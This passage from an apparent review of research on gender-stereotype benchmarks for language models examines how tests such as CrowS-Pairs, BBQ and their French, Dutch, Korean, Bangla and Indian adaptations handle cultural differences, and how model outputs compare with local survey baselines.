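Nangia and colleagues left the group words out of the sum because some are more common than others. A model will assign "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" whatever it has learned about Black women. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher score, and 50% means no overall preference. On the gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0, RoBERTa 57.3 and ALBERT 64.9. Sampling error with 262 pairs is about 3 points, so BERT and RoBERTa are not measurably different.

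The benchmark uses equal treatment as its reference point, but Americans chose its sentences. Nangia and colleagues acknowledged that its biases are specific to the United States, and wrote that a model that "does not incorporate American cultural stereotypes" would get the ideal score of 50%. In another country, a model could therefore score 50% either because it treats the sexes alike or because it has learned different stereotypes.

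An invented example shows the effect. Of 100 imported pairs, suppose that 70 express stereotypes that people in the new country share, 20 mean nothing there and 10 run the other way. A model trained on local text prefers the locally stereotyped sentence 70% of the time, and has no preference where there is no stereotype. Its score on the American test will be

$$0.7\times 70+0.2\times 50+0.1\times 30=62,$$

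which makes the model look less biased than it is. Stereotypes that exist only in the new country don't affect the score at all, because the test has no sentences about them.

### French and Dutch versions

Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, translated the benchmark themselves and recorded how they handled each pair. They left out 41 of the 1,508 pairs, marking 24 as specific to American culture and 17 as untranslatable. They also made about 520 cultural adjustments, 361 of them to people's names. In another adjustment, a sentence about Mexicans and tacos became one about Moroccans and couscous.

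Another 150 pairs had faults that would have mattered in any country. In 64, the two sentences differed in meaning as well as in the group they named. In one such pair, women always get into situations and men *don't* always get into situations, so a model's preference could depend on the "don't". Another 64 contrasted groups of different kinds, such as poor people with white people, and 22 had stray differences in wording. These faults affected about 10% of the benchmark, while less than 2% of it was marked as American culture.

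Taken alone, these numbers suggest that most American stereotypes work well enough in France. They probably understate the cultural problem, because a translator can write a good French sentence about a stereotype that few French people hold. In one pair of sentences, either Cathy or Mark goes shoe shopping at the mall. Névéol and colleagues thought the stereotype behind it, that women like shopping for shoes, was stronger in the United States than in France. The scoring can't reflect this difference because every pair counts equally.

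The team also asked volunteers which kind of bias each translated sentence expressed, and in 18% of 2,599 judgements they answered none. The researchers checked a sample of these and found that some sentences were closely tied to American culture, while in others the bias was hard to see from one sentence alone. "Marie was scared of the spider and shrieked" relies on a stereotype about women, but it could also just describe Marie. The true share of stereotypes that fail in France is probably somewhere between the translators' 2% and the volunteers' 18%.

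French grammar also made translation harder. The natural translation of "women talk a lot" is *les femmes sont bavardes*, but the adjective becomes *bavards* for men, so the sentences about women and men would differ in the adjective as well as the noun. The translators instead chose an expression that stays the same for both sexes.

To find stereotypes that the Americans had missed, Névéol and colleagues collected new ones from 26 volunteers, recruited largely through the French research community. This added 210 sentence pairs, about 60 of them on gender. In one, the speaker is surprised that girls read *L'Équipe*, a French sports newspaper. The new pairs did not consistently show more or less bias than the translated ones. CamemBERT, a French model, scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 56.1% of the new pairs and 59.9% of the translated ones, while the figures for a multilingual version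 of BERT were 57.1% and 50.2%. With so few new pairs, chance could explain much of these differences.

Strazda and Spanakis (2025) removed 45 pairs when they made *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, many of which the French team had also removed. Some, such as those that mention the Amish, made little sense in the Netherlands, and others were incoherent. They don't give separate counts for the two reasons. They repaired gender pairs such as "Men are hunters" and "Women are not hunters" by removing the "not". The Dutch version still has 262 gender pairs, although some pairs changed category. Two native speakers checked the machine translations for fluency and correctness, but Strazda and Spanakis did not survey Dutch people about whether they know these stereotypes.

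The two Dutch models in the main comparison scored 54.8 overall, compared with 55.0 and 58.3 for French models and 61.5 and 65.1 for English ones. Strazda and Spanakis attribute the differences to the models' designs, their training data and differences between cultures. Dutch text may contain fewer of the American stereotypes in the test, so we can't tell from the scores whether the Dutch models are less biased or have only learned fewer American stereotypes.

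### KoBBQ and the Korean public

The Korean adaptation was more careful about what local people believe. It started from BBQ, a benchmark that Parrish and colleagues built for the United States in 2022. Each BBQ item is a short story about two people and a multiple-choice question. In one, a grandfather and his grandson stand outside a Walmart trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The first half of the story doesn't settle this, so the right answer given only that half is "unknown". The second half settles it, and in some versions the answer goes against the stereotype. Each story is a template whose people and wording can vary.

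For *KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), four of the researchers, all native Koreans, sorted the American templates into three classes. They transferred a template if the stereotype also exists in Korea, sometimes with changes of detail, such as replacing Walmart with the Korean chain E-Mart. They changed the target group if Koreans hold the stereotype about different people. They removed templates that did not fit Korea at all, such as one about Americans' obsession with guns. They also wrote new templates from research articles, surveys and news reports, for example on people's home regions and educational backgrounds.

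A survey company then put each question to 100 South Koreans, balanced by sex and age. If the target group was uncertain, respondents ticked every group that fits the stereotype "in the common perception of Korean society". A group became a target if it received at least twice as many votes as it would have if votes were spread evenly. For templates with a fixed target, including those on gender, respondents compared two groups and picked the one the stereotype describes, or answered that no stereotype exists. These are clear questions about awareness of stereotypes, and 100 answers to each is far more than most benchmarks collect.

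Jin and colleagues kept a template with a fixed target only if it passed two thresholds. More than two-thirds of the people who named a group had to name the expected one, and no more than half of all respondents could deny that the stereotype exists. A template could therefore pass with only 34 people out of 100 naming the expected group, if 50 saw no stereotype and the other 16 named a different group. Most templates must have had much more support than that, since on average only 18.8% of respondents saw no stereotype. Jin and colleagues also dropped templates that fewer than half of readers understood correctly.

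The researchers removed 48 of the American templates. The final benchmark has 268 templates: 107 transferred, 42 with new target groups and 119 newly written. All the gender templates were transferred, and their number fell from 29 to 25 after the survey and comprehension checks.

This is fairly good evidence that Koreans recognise most of the American gender stereotypes in BBQ. It doesn't show that BBQ covers the important Korean stereotypes, because none of the 119 new templates is in the gender category. A test that takes all its gender items from an American list is unlikely to include, for example, the Korean view that men are more collectivistic than women.

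Jin and colleagues then compared their version with a plain machine translation of BBQ. For stories that don't settle the question, they calculated

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}-\text{counter-stereotyped answers}}{\text{all answers}},$$

which is 0 for a model that always answers "unknown" and 1 for one that always follows the stereotype. These are the results on the transferred templates for five models from 2023. A sixth model mostly guessed.

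| Model | Bias, adapted version | Bias, machine translation | Accuracy when the story gives the answer, adapted / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 95% / 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.183 | 0.120 | 80% / 66% |
| Claude 2 | 0.151 | 0.105 | 81% / 64% |
| Claude Instant | 0.296 | 0.205 | 87% / 77% |
| CLOVA X | 0.048 | 0.043 | 71% / 57% |

All five models look less biased on the machine translation. They also understood it less well, and a model that can't follow a story has less chance to apply a stereotype to it. Jin and colleagues take the comparison as proof that tests need cultural adaptation as well as good translation. But the transferred templates, including the gender ones, contain the same stereotypes in both versions, so better Korean and familiar details explain the gap. The templates with new target groups could show the effect of culture more directly, but their results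 are mixed. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the adapted version (0.080 against 0.034) and GPT-4 scored lower (0.008 against 0.033).

Culture has its clearest effect on items whose American answer key is wrong in Korea. BBQ links drug use with poor people, but Koreans associate it with rich people. Under the American key, a model that follows the Korean stereotype would be scored as resisting a stereotype. The models were also more biased on the newly written templates than on those from the other two sources, at least when the story left the answer open. GPT-4 could not have replaced the survey. When Jin and colleagues asked it to pick the target groups for the changed templates, it chose exactly the same groups as the Korean public only 24% of the time.

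### BanglaBBQ

Researchers in Dhaka sorted 343 American templates in a similar way for *BanglaBBQ* (October 2026). They translated 76 directly, modified 64 and removed 203. Of those removed, 168 came from five categories that they dropped entirely, including nationality, race and sexual orientation. The Korean researchers had kept about half of the sexual orientation templates after their survey.

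Of 50 gender templates, the Dhaka team translated 13, modified 30 and removed 7. In Korea, every gender template was transferable, but much of this difference comes from how the two teams defined their classes. The Dhaka team counted a template as modified if the stereotype held but an American detail, such as a first name or a supermarket, had to be changed. The Korean team counted the same change as a simple transfer, so the 30 modified templates don't represent 30 stereotypes that differ between the countries. The removals are better evidence of a cultural difference. They include templates on transgender people, because the American distinction between transgender and cisgender doesn't fully match the identity of *hijra*, a distinct gender group in Bangladesh.

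However, the researchers sorted the American templates themselves, without a survey, and no outside raters judged the adapted ones. Raters judged only the new templates, which the researchers drafted largely with the help of chatbots and linked to published sources about Bangladesh. The team kept 372 of the 466 new templates. To be kept, a template needed at least two of three students to identify the intended group, and the three had to rate the attitude as common enough. A separate group of students who read the templates in Bangla would have kept 396.

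The new category on marital status contains much that concerns women, though none of the new categories is called gender. Its templates cover divorced women, widows, deserted wives and working mothers, among others, in situations involving housing, hiring, inheritance and remarriage. A landlord's suspicion of a divorced woman is a stereotype about a woman, but the team found it outside the American gender category. Counting only the items labelled "gender" therefore misses some of the local material.

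All four models the team tested were more biased on the new templates the students accepted than on those they rejected. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.475 on the accepted English templates and 0.179 on the rejected ones, where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. This suggests that the students recognised associations that models have also learned. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two sets cover different mixes of topics and the team settled on its acceptance rule after seeing the first results.

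### Who chose the stereotypes

A benchmark can have less local input than its name suggests. In *IndiBias*, Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) point out that beliefs about women vary even within India. They give the example that people see women in traditional dress as conservative in Rajasthan but as cultural ambassadors in West Bengal. But their gender sentences come from the American benchmark CrowS-Pairs. They kept 542 of its pairs, of which 45.6%, or about 247, are on gender. The 258 pairs they added are on religion and caste.

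One of the sentence pairs inherited from the American test has a man or a woman challenging someone to a duel, which is not typical of Indian life. The pair also couldn't be translated directly. Hindi pronouns have no gender, so "he" and "she" both became *vah* and the two sentences were identical. The team replaced the pronouns with "a man" and "a woman", which makes gender more prominent than it was in the English.

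*IndiBias* also lists traits for various groups, including women and men. ChatGPT and a related model proposed the traits, and *IndiBias* kept those that at least two of three annotators recognised as common stereotypes in India. This does check the traits locally, but annotators could only accept or reject the models' suggestions.

The most local approach is to let people supply the stereotypes themselves. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, with 83 participants from 15 countries at a workshop and an online programming event. Participants saw a nationality paired with an attribute, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could add their own associations for others to rate. This produced 4,789 associations, all about nationalities and none about gender as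 such.

GPT-5.2 had a bias score of −0.01 on CrowS-Pairs but 0.41 on the Latin American set, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 and 0.52. Developers may have fixed the American stereotypes and left the others alone, which would explain part of the gap, but the two tests also measure different things. The Latin American test measures which country a model links with an attribute, and many of the attributes are foods or landmarks. A link between Chile and piscola, a drink made from pisco and cola, may reflect only factual knowledge about Chile.

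Local raters may also be reluctant to report unflattering stereotypes about themselves. When participants rated how well known associations with their own country were, positive ones averaged 4.27 out of 5 and negative ones 3.51. For other countries, the averages were 3.53 and 3.43. People may hear more praise of their country at home, but reluctance could also explain the gap, and it could affect raters asked about their own sex in the same way.

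*EuroGEST* (2025), by Rowe and colleagues, relies on experts instead. It extends an earlier benchmark to 29 European languages besides English. Gender experts helped define the benchmark's 16 stereotypes about women and men. Because the same 16 appear in every language, researchers can compare how strongly a model shows each one in, say, Polish and Portuguese. But the benchmark can't detect stereotypes outside those 16.

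| Benchmark | Who proposed the gender stereotypes | Who checked them for the new country |
|---|---|---|
| Névéol and colleagues | US workers, plus French volunteers for about 60 pairs | The translators and volunteers |
| Strazda and Spanakis | US workers | Two native speakers, mainly for language |
| Jin and colleagues | Parrish and colleagues | 100 Koreans per question |
| *BanglaBBQ*, adapted part | Parrish and colleagues | The researchers |
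| Sahoo and colleagues, sentence pairs | US workers | Five annotators, mainly for translation |
| *EuroGEST* | Gender experts | Reviewers of the translations |

Of these six, only the French benchmark added new local sentences in its gender category, and only the Korean one included a public survey about the imported stereotypes. Researchers readily replaced American material on race, religion and nationality, but mostly kept the material on gender. The French and Brazilian ratings of cooks suggest that keeping American gender material is safer for broad traits than for particular jobs.

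### Faults that have nothing to do with nationality

Where a test was made may matter less than this section suggests, because many of the items are flawed even in their own country. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, and listed pitfalls in how the sentences were constructed and in the idea of a stereotype behind them. Névéol and colleagues found several of the same problems while translating. They made 150 repairs, compared with the 24 pairs they marked as American culture.

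Nangia and colleagues had noticed some of this. They counted 23 pairs in which the difference between the sentences doesn't isolate the stereotype. They also questioned a pair in which a rider, named DeShawn in one sentence and Hunter in the other, clutches the reins after seeing members of the Ku Klux Klan. A model that associates more alarm with the typically Black name is reflecting American history, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want to remove that association.

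The objection is right that local raters can't make up for a badly built item, but repairing the items changed the results surprisingly little. Névéol and colleagues also corrected the English pairs and removed the untranslatable ones, and the English models scored about the same as before. The faults make a score harder to interpret, even if they hardly change its size. They are also easier to fix than a lack of local knowledge, because a careful editor can remove a stray "don't" without knowing what people in Dhaka believe about widows.

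American tests also disagree with one another. StereoSet, another crowdsourced benchmark from 2020, usually keeps the group the same and changes the attribute, as in "My mother is very overbearing" and "My mother is very accomplished". Nangia and colleagues, who created CrowS-Pairs, had five people judge each of 100 examples from both benchmarks. A majority found 62% of the StereoSet examples valid, compared with 80% from CrowS-Pairs, so a fifth of their own examples failed. When they scored models on both benchmarks with the same formula, BERT and RoBERTa tied at 60.8 on StereoSet, but RoBERTa was more biased on CrowS-Pairs, scoring 64.1 to BERT's 60.5.

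In 2025, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that the gender items in each of these two benchmarks cover only some components of gender stereotypes, and in different proportions, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. When they rebalanced the items using a framework from social psychology, the two sets of results correlated more closely. Some of the difference in results therefore came from which stereotypes the workers happened to write about. Two groups of Americans can produce tests that give different results, so American origin alone doesn't determine what a test measures.

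The way researchers put the question to a model can matter as much as the items. To test models that write text, Strazda and Spanakis showed them both sentences of a pair and asked which was more likely. On the gender pairs, Mistral 7B chose the stereotyped sentence 61% of the time. This rose to 93% when they asked it to choose as a bad, mean person would, and fell to 24% for a good, kind person. The prompt printed in their paper also puts the more stereotyped sentence first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look biased in any country. Jin and colleagues avoided this by rotating the order of the answers. In the Bangladeshi study *BanglaBBQ*, GPT-4.1-mini's English scores ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 depending only on the wording of the instructions. That range is wider than most gaps between the adapted and machine-translated versions of the Korean test.

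## Comparing models with what people in each country say

An adapted benchmark still needs an answer key written before the test begins. Researchers can avoid some of that work by using a local baseline, which means asking a model and people in the country the same question and comparing their answers. Two studies from 2026 did this for several countries. One asked people who does which work, and the other used people's descriptions of themselves.

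### Secretaries and hairdressers in four countries

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 adults: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents said who in their country most often does each of 12 jobs, such as engineer and market farmer, and 10 household tasks, such as shopping for groceries. They answered on a five-point scale, scored from −2 ("almost always men") to +2 ("almost always women"), with 0 for "equally". Each country's score for a job or task is the average of its respondents' answers.

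Respondents in all four countries associated care of the elderly with women, and engineering and handicrafts with men. They differed most over service jobs. Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, but Indians associated them with men. Americans also strongly associated hairdressing with women, while Kenyans and Nigerians did so moderately and Indians were close to neutral.

The wording of the survey items may explain part of both contrasts. One item was the single word "Secretary", which in India is also the title of the most senior civil servant in a ministry. The other was "Hairdresser or Beautician". Many Indian barbers are men and many beauticians are women, so a neutral average could come from two strong, opposite associations. The American raters in 2016 had similar trouble with the pair hairdresser:barber.

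Because the question was about who does the work, Kazemi and colleagues could check the answers against labour statistics. Across the 12 occupations, the American answers correlated with official figures at 0.95. The Indian answers correlated at 0.42, which could be chance with so few occupations. For jobs in India's formal sector, such as doctor, legislator and secretary, the correlation was 0.89, but this is based on only five or six jobs. For informal work there was no correlation. The researchers point out that official surveys miss much of the informal work that women do. This is a plausible explanation, but the respondents may also have known less about who grows food in villages than about who works in offices.

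This baseline measures who people believe does each job, not who they think should do it. In the United States, it is almost a substitute for workforce statistics.

The researchers recruited everyone through Facebook advertisements and ran the survey in Facebook Messenger. They acknowledge that this favours younger, more urban and more educated people, but argue that these people are also the most likely to use language models. This is a fair defence for comparing a model's stories with the beliefs of its probable users, but a weaker one for claims about whole countries. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, for example, and 23% of them were women.

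The American sample was deliberately small because the United States already has plenty of statistics. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average for the 30 Americans has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.1 for the 205 Indians. Thirty people are enough to show that Americans think of secretaries as women, but not to measure small differences from other countries.

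### What models answered and what they wrote

Kazemi and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. GPT-5.1 was the only leading commercial model, four were general models that anyone can download, and three were adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. In the first test, each model answered the survey question in its own words, and another program converted the answer to the five-point scale. In the second, each model wrote a piece of media, such as a film or podcast script, about an Indian, Kenyan, Nigerian or American person in one of the 22 roles. The request did not mention gender. A piece with a female main character scored +2, one with a male main character scored −2, and one that left the main character's gender unclear scored 0.

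When asked directly, the five general models gave answers that correlated closely with the survey, at an average of 0.81 across the four countries. But correlation ignores differences in overall level. If people score three roles at 0, +1 and +2 and a model scores them at −2, −1 and 0, the correlation is 1, even though the model places every role two points closer to "men".

Roles that everyone agrees on also raise the figure, because a model that gave American answers about every country would still be right about elder care and engineering in India. A stricter test of local knowledge would check whether a model's answers about India fit the Indian survey better than the American one, particularly on secretaries and hairdressers.

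In the writing test, the models' scores moved 0.72 points towards men, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.10. The shift depended heavily on the language of the request:

| Country and language | Men in direct answers | Men in written media | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
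| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

The percentages are converted from the scores, with "most often men" counted as 75% men and an unclear story as 50%. The first three shifts are statistically clear, the American one is borderline, and the last four could be due to chance. An audit in English alone would have missed most of the effect in India and much of it in Kenya and Nigeria.

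The share of men in the English stories is 51.3% for all four countries. Such an exact match across four separate sets of stories is surprising. It may come from how the researchers processed the data, though it is also possible that naming a country made almost no difference to the sex of the main character. The overall figure of 0.72 seems to leave out the English stories. It is based on 37,707 responses, 22,000 fewer than the 59,707 behind the figures in the table, and the models were asked to write exactly 22,000 stories in English.

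The prompts may have contributed to the differences between languages. In the paper's Hindi example, the word for "person" and the verb endings are grammatically masculine, which could nudge a model towards a man. But Yoruba has no grammatical gender, and its shift was nearly as large. The Hausa example asks for a story about several Nigerians instead of one, which may partly explain why Hausa didn't follow the other local languages.

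The size of the shift also depends on how the direct answers are scored. Three other scoring programs gave shifts of 0.42 to 0.58 points. When the researchers reduced the direct answers to the same three values as the stories, the shift was 0.54 and borderline significant. So there is probably a shift towards men, but 0.72 is at the high end of the estimates.

The stories contained fewer women overall than the direct answers, but they were less stereotyped about some roles. The largest change was for cooks, from +1.16 in direct answers to −0.94 in the stories. This shift towards men went against the models' own answers, which associated cooks with women. The researchers report a mistranslation of "cook" in Yoruba, but that alone could not produce a drop of 2.1 points. Seven roles moved towards women, including doctors (from −0.81 to −0.33) and legislators (from −1.44 to −0.66). Kazemi and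 colleagues suggest that these roles were already so male that they had little room to move further, but the scale goes down to −2, so doctors had plenty of room.

The researchers connect the overall pattern with film and television, where earlier content analyses found that about 75% of characters are men. The average in the models' writing was 66%. This would make sense if the models learned to write scripts from existing ones. The result for UlizaLlama3, the Kenyan model, also suggests that training text matters. It was the only adapted model to move towards women, although the change was borderline, and its developers had trained it on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers.

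### A personality test for Candidate A

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on personality, using a 100-statement questionnaire that measures six broad traits. The differences were largest for emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence on others and sentimentality. One emotionality statement is about feeling like crying when other people cry.

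Each model played a hiring manager who had already decided to hire "Candidate A" and then rated the candidate on every statement. The only personal detail given was the candidate's sex. Six models did this 400 times for a woman and 400 times for a man, in each of English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. Choi and colleagues included the hiring decision because evidence of competence usually makes people rely less on stereotypes. They conclude that it had no such effect on the models, but the experiment can't show this because it had no version without the hiring decision.

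They report the difference between the sexes as an effect size, Cohen's $d$:

$$d=\frac{\text{average for women}-\text{average for men}}{\text{average standard deviation within each sex}}.$$

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary. A $d$ of 1 means that the averages for women and men are one standard deviation apart. The largest result came from Claude Opus 4.5 in Korean. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave women an average of 3.224 for emotionality and men 2.813, with standard deviations of 0.206 and 0.196, so

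$$d=\frac{3.224-2.813}{(0.206+0.196)/2}=\frac{0.411}{0.201}\approx 2.04.$$

The Korean baseline was 0.41, so the model's figure is about five times as large. (The gap of 0.41 points on the scale happens to have the same digits, but it is a different quantity.)

Part of this ratio comes from the formula. The standard deviation shows how much individuals differ when the raters are people, but for a model it shows how much its ratings of the same imaginary candidate change when it repeats the task. Claude was consistent, so the formula divided a modest gap by a very small number. A model that always rated women 0.01 points higher and never varied would have an infinite effect size.

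If the standard deviation among Koreans were 0.6 points, which is plausible for such a scale, the baseline of 0.41 standard deviations would be a gap of about 0.25 points between women and men. Claude's gap of 0.41 points would then be 1.7 times as large, not five times.

This table gives each effect size, with the gap in points on the five-point scale in brackets. Each gap is the published effect size multiplied by the published standard deviation.

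| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 (0.41) | 2.04 (0.41) | 1.72 (0.53) | 1.52 (0.36) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.42) | 1.35 (0.35) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.52 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.10) |
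| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| People describing themselves | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The human data come from the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong, but not mainland China. Choi and colleagues conclude that stereotyping can increase when a model developed mainly for English is used in another language, and their main example is Claude in Korean. But Claude's gap in points was the same in both languages, and its effect size was larger in Korean because its ratings varied less. The difference between the two groups of models is more robust, with an average gap of 0.33 points for the three American models and 0.08 for the three developed for East Asian markets.

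### Self-descriptions are not stereotypes

The human figures in Choi and colleagues' comparison come from an earlier online study in which people in 48 countries described their own personalities. The figure of 0.41 means Korean women described themselves as somewhat more emotional than Korean men did. It doesn't measure what Koreans believe about women and men in general, or how they would describe a stranger if they knew only the person's sex. Choi and colleagues state that the two measurements are different in kind, and present the comparison as one of size only.

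The ratio of five therefore suggests that the model describes women and men as more different than Koreans' self-descriptions do, but not that it has a stronger stereotype than Koreans have. In older research by Williams and Best, young people's self-descriptions matched gender stereotypes only weakly, so Koreans might well report a larger gender gap for Candidate A than for themselves. Researchers could test this by having Koreans complete the questionnaire about the same imaginary candidate.

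Countries could also rank differently on self-descriptions than on stereotypes. *Sex differences in personality are larger in gender equal countries* confirmed this pattern with data from 22 countries. Yet Bosson and colleagues found that one double standard in what people expect of women and men was larger in less equal countries. A baseline built from self-descriptions may therefore show the largest gender differences in countries where some expectations about gender are weakest.

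The choice of baseline affects how biased a model appears. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an effect size of 0.80 in English, below the American baseline of 0.98, and 0.64 in Korean, above the Korean baseline of 0.41. So it appears to understate the difference between the sexes in English and exaggerate it in Korean, even though its effect size was larger in English.

A model's overall score can be close to a country's baseline even when its scores for individual traits are not. Syn-Pro, a model built for Japan, scored 0.54 overall in Japanese, close to the Japanese baseline of 0.47. It scored well above the baseline for sentimentality (0.63 against 0.39) and below it for fearfulness (0.26 against 0.41). It also rated men as very slightly more anxious, although Japanese women had described themselves as the more anxious sex. These errors roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

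### Newer models

Both studies tested models that are no longer the latest. The most capable model in the media study was GPT-5.1. The personality study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the three East Asian models in January 2026. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic has introduced Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

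Developers' reports offer some information about newer models, but they don't replace a comparison with local answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to its previous models on prompts about bias. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI evaluates bias with a test of "first-person fairness", which measures whether a chatbot treats users differently depending on who they are. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which describes an earlier version of this test, acknowledges that it focuses mainly on English conversations and common American names. A good result on such a test wouldn't show how the model describes a secretary when writing in Hindi.

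In the media study, GPT-5.1 had the smallest shift towards men of the general models, at 0.52 points compared with 1.09 for the oldest Llama model. Better models may therefore have a smaller shift, but these two models also differ in size, developer and training, and one comparison can't establish a trend.

### What a local baseline can show

Suppose a model writes the same story, with a female secretary, for American and Indian readers. The story matches the American association of secretaries with women but goes against the Indian association of secretaries with men. With a male secretary, the reverse is true. A test that uses one answer key for both countries will misjudge the story for one of them, and a local survey can reveal the mistake.

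Recent studies still often judge models against something other than what people in each country say. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who write with a model's help, labels an occupation as female-stereotyped if at least 60% of its American workers are women. This rule is clear and easy to repeat, but for secretaries it would contradict the Indian survey.

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had models write texts set in India and scored them with lists of stereotypically male and female words. The researchers compiled the lists in English, translated them into Hindi and refined them with native speakers. They also had three annotators check a sample of the texts. Parallel lists make the two languages easier to compare, but like translated benchmarks, they probably miss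 stereotypes specific to India. The study counts beauticians as a female-stereotyped occupation, whereas Indians in the four-country survey gave "Hairdresser or Beautician" a nearly neutral score. The two may not conflict, since the survey item also included hairdressers.

Local raters don't guarantee a local baseline either. *From Language to Country to Valence* had people living in Canada, Australia, Mexico and Spain judge which online posts from their country contained stereotypes. Models then chose between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical version ten times for each item. If a model chose the stereotypical version $X$ times, its score was

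$$\frac{2\,|X-5|}{10}.$$

A model scores 1 if all ten of its choices are stereotypical or if all ten are counter-stereotypical. The raters determined which version was which, but the score doesn't use that information. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25. On gender, the six models averaged 0.29 for the Australian posts and 0.20 for the Canadian ones. This doesn't show that models have stronger stereotypes about Australians, because the posts were different and the score is the same whichever way a model leans. The researchers didn't ask Australians and Canadians to make the same choices, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

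A model can match local beliefs perfectly and still repeat a stereotype, which limits the usefulness of a local baseline. Respondents in all four countries said that women usually care for elderly relatives. A model whose stories nearly always gave this task to a woman would agree with them, but it would also repeatedly expose audiences to the same stereotype.

What a match means also depends on the task. If a user asks who usually works as a secretary in India, an answer that agrees with well-informed Indians is probably correct, and it would be odd to call it biased for that reason alone. But a film script about a secretary doesn't need to show a typical case. The model can make the secretary a man or a woman, and the survey only measures how common people would consider that choice.

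*Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories written by models, starts from a principle instead of a survey. The principle is that if nothing is known about a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the story. Researchers can test this in any country by changing the child's gender and comparing the stories. A survey might show that local parents expect different stories for girls and boys, but that would not change whether a model had followed the principle.

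The two kinds of standard can conflict. Kazemi and colleagues added instructions to their requests for media. Without these, GPT-5.1's stories correlated with the local surveys at 0.45. When the researchers asked for balanced representation of the genders, the correlation fell to −0.22 and the stories overrepresented women. When they asked the model not to default to a male protagonist, the correlation fell to −0.09. An instruction to match the actual demographics of each job in the country avoided this overshoot but didn't reliably bring any model closer to the surveys. On this evidence, a short instruction is not a dependable way to match local beliefs, whether or not that is a proper aim.

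## Does cultural difference rule out a single standard?

Bhutani and colleagues concluded from their work in 20 languages that English tests, or translations of them, are not enough to judge a multilingual model. Their stereotypes concerned nationality, but the same reasoning applies to gender. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An association is a stereotype because of beliefs that people in a society share.
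2. Those beliefs differ between societies.
3. Raters report the beliefs of their own society.
4. People use the same language models in many societies.
5. Therefore, one country's ratings do not measure stereotypes in the other countries where people use the models.

This argument is about measurement, not right and wrong. The further claim that an output can only be biased relative to some society needs a different kind of support.

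### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is mostly a matter of definition. It fits both Blum's account of cultural stereotypes and the definition that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. It fails on the broad definition in Beeghly's later book, which counts any characterisation of women as a collective as stereotyping, whoever does it. On that definition, a model could produce a stereotype that no society holds. But adopting it also removes the main reason for surveying raters, since a survey can only measure what people share.

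The evidence supports premise 2 in a limited form. Some beliefs differ, such as those about cooks in France and Brazil, while others are much the same nearly everywhere. That limits the conclusion too. If $A$ is the set of associations that American raters label as stereotypes and $L$ is the set of stereotypes in another country, two different fractions matter:

$$\text{share of the American list that holds locally}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|A|},\qquad \text{share of local stereotypes on the list}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|L|}.$$

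Suppose American raters label 100 items as stereotypes, and 85 of these are also stereotypes in another country, which has 170 in all. The American labels would be right for that country 85% of the time but would cover only half of its stereotypes. A label would then be good evidence that a stereotype exists there, but a missing label would be poor evidence that it doesn't. The Korean adaptation of BBQ gives a rough idea of how often American labels hold elsewhere, since 25 of the 29 American gender templates were kept after the survey and comprehension checks. Coverage is much harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of any country's stereotypes.

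Whether premise 3 holds depends on how the form is worded. The Korean survey specified which society respondents were to describe, but the American form of 2016 did not. The six raters who called netball:rugby a stereotype can hardly have been reporting a common American belief. Even if premise 3 fails, that rarely supports using a single pool of raters, because ratings that don't reliably describe the United States are unlikely to describe Korea.

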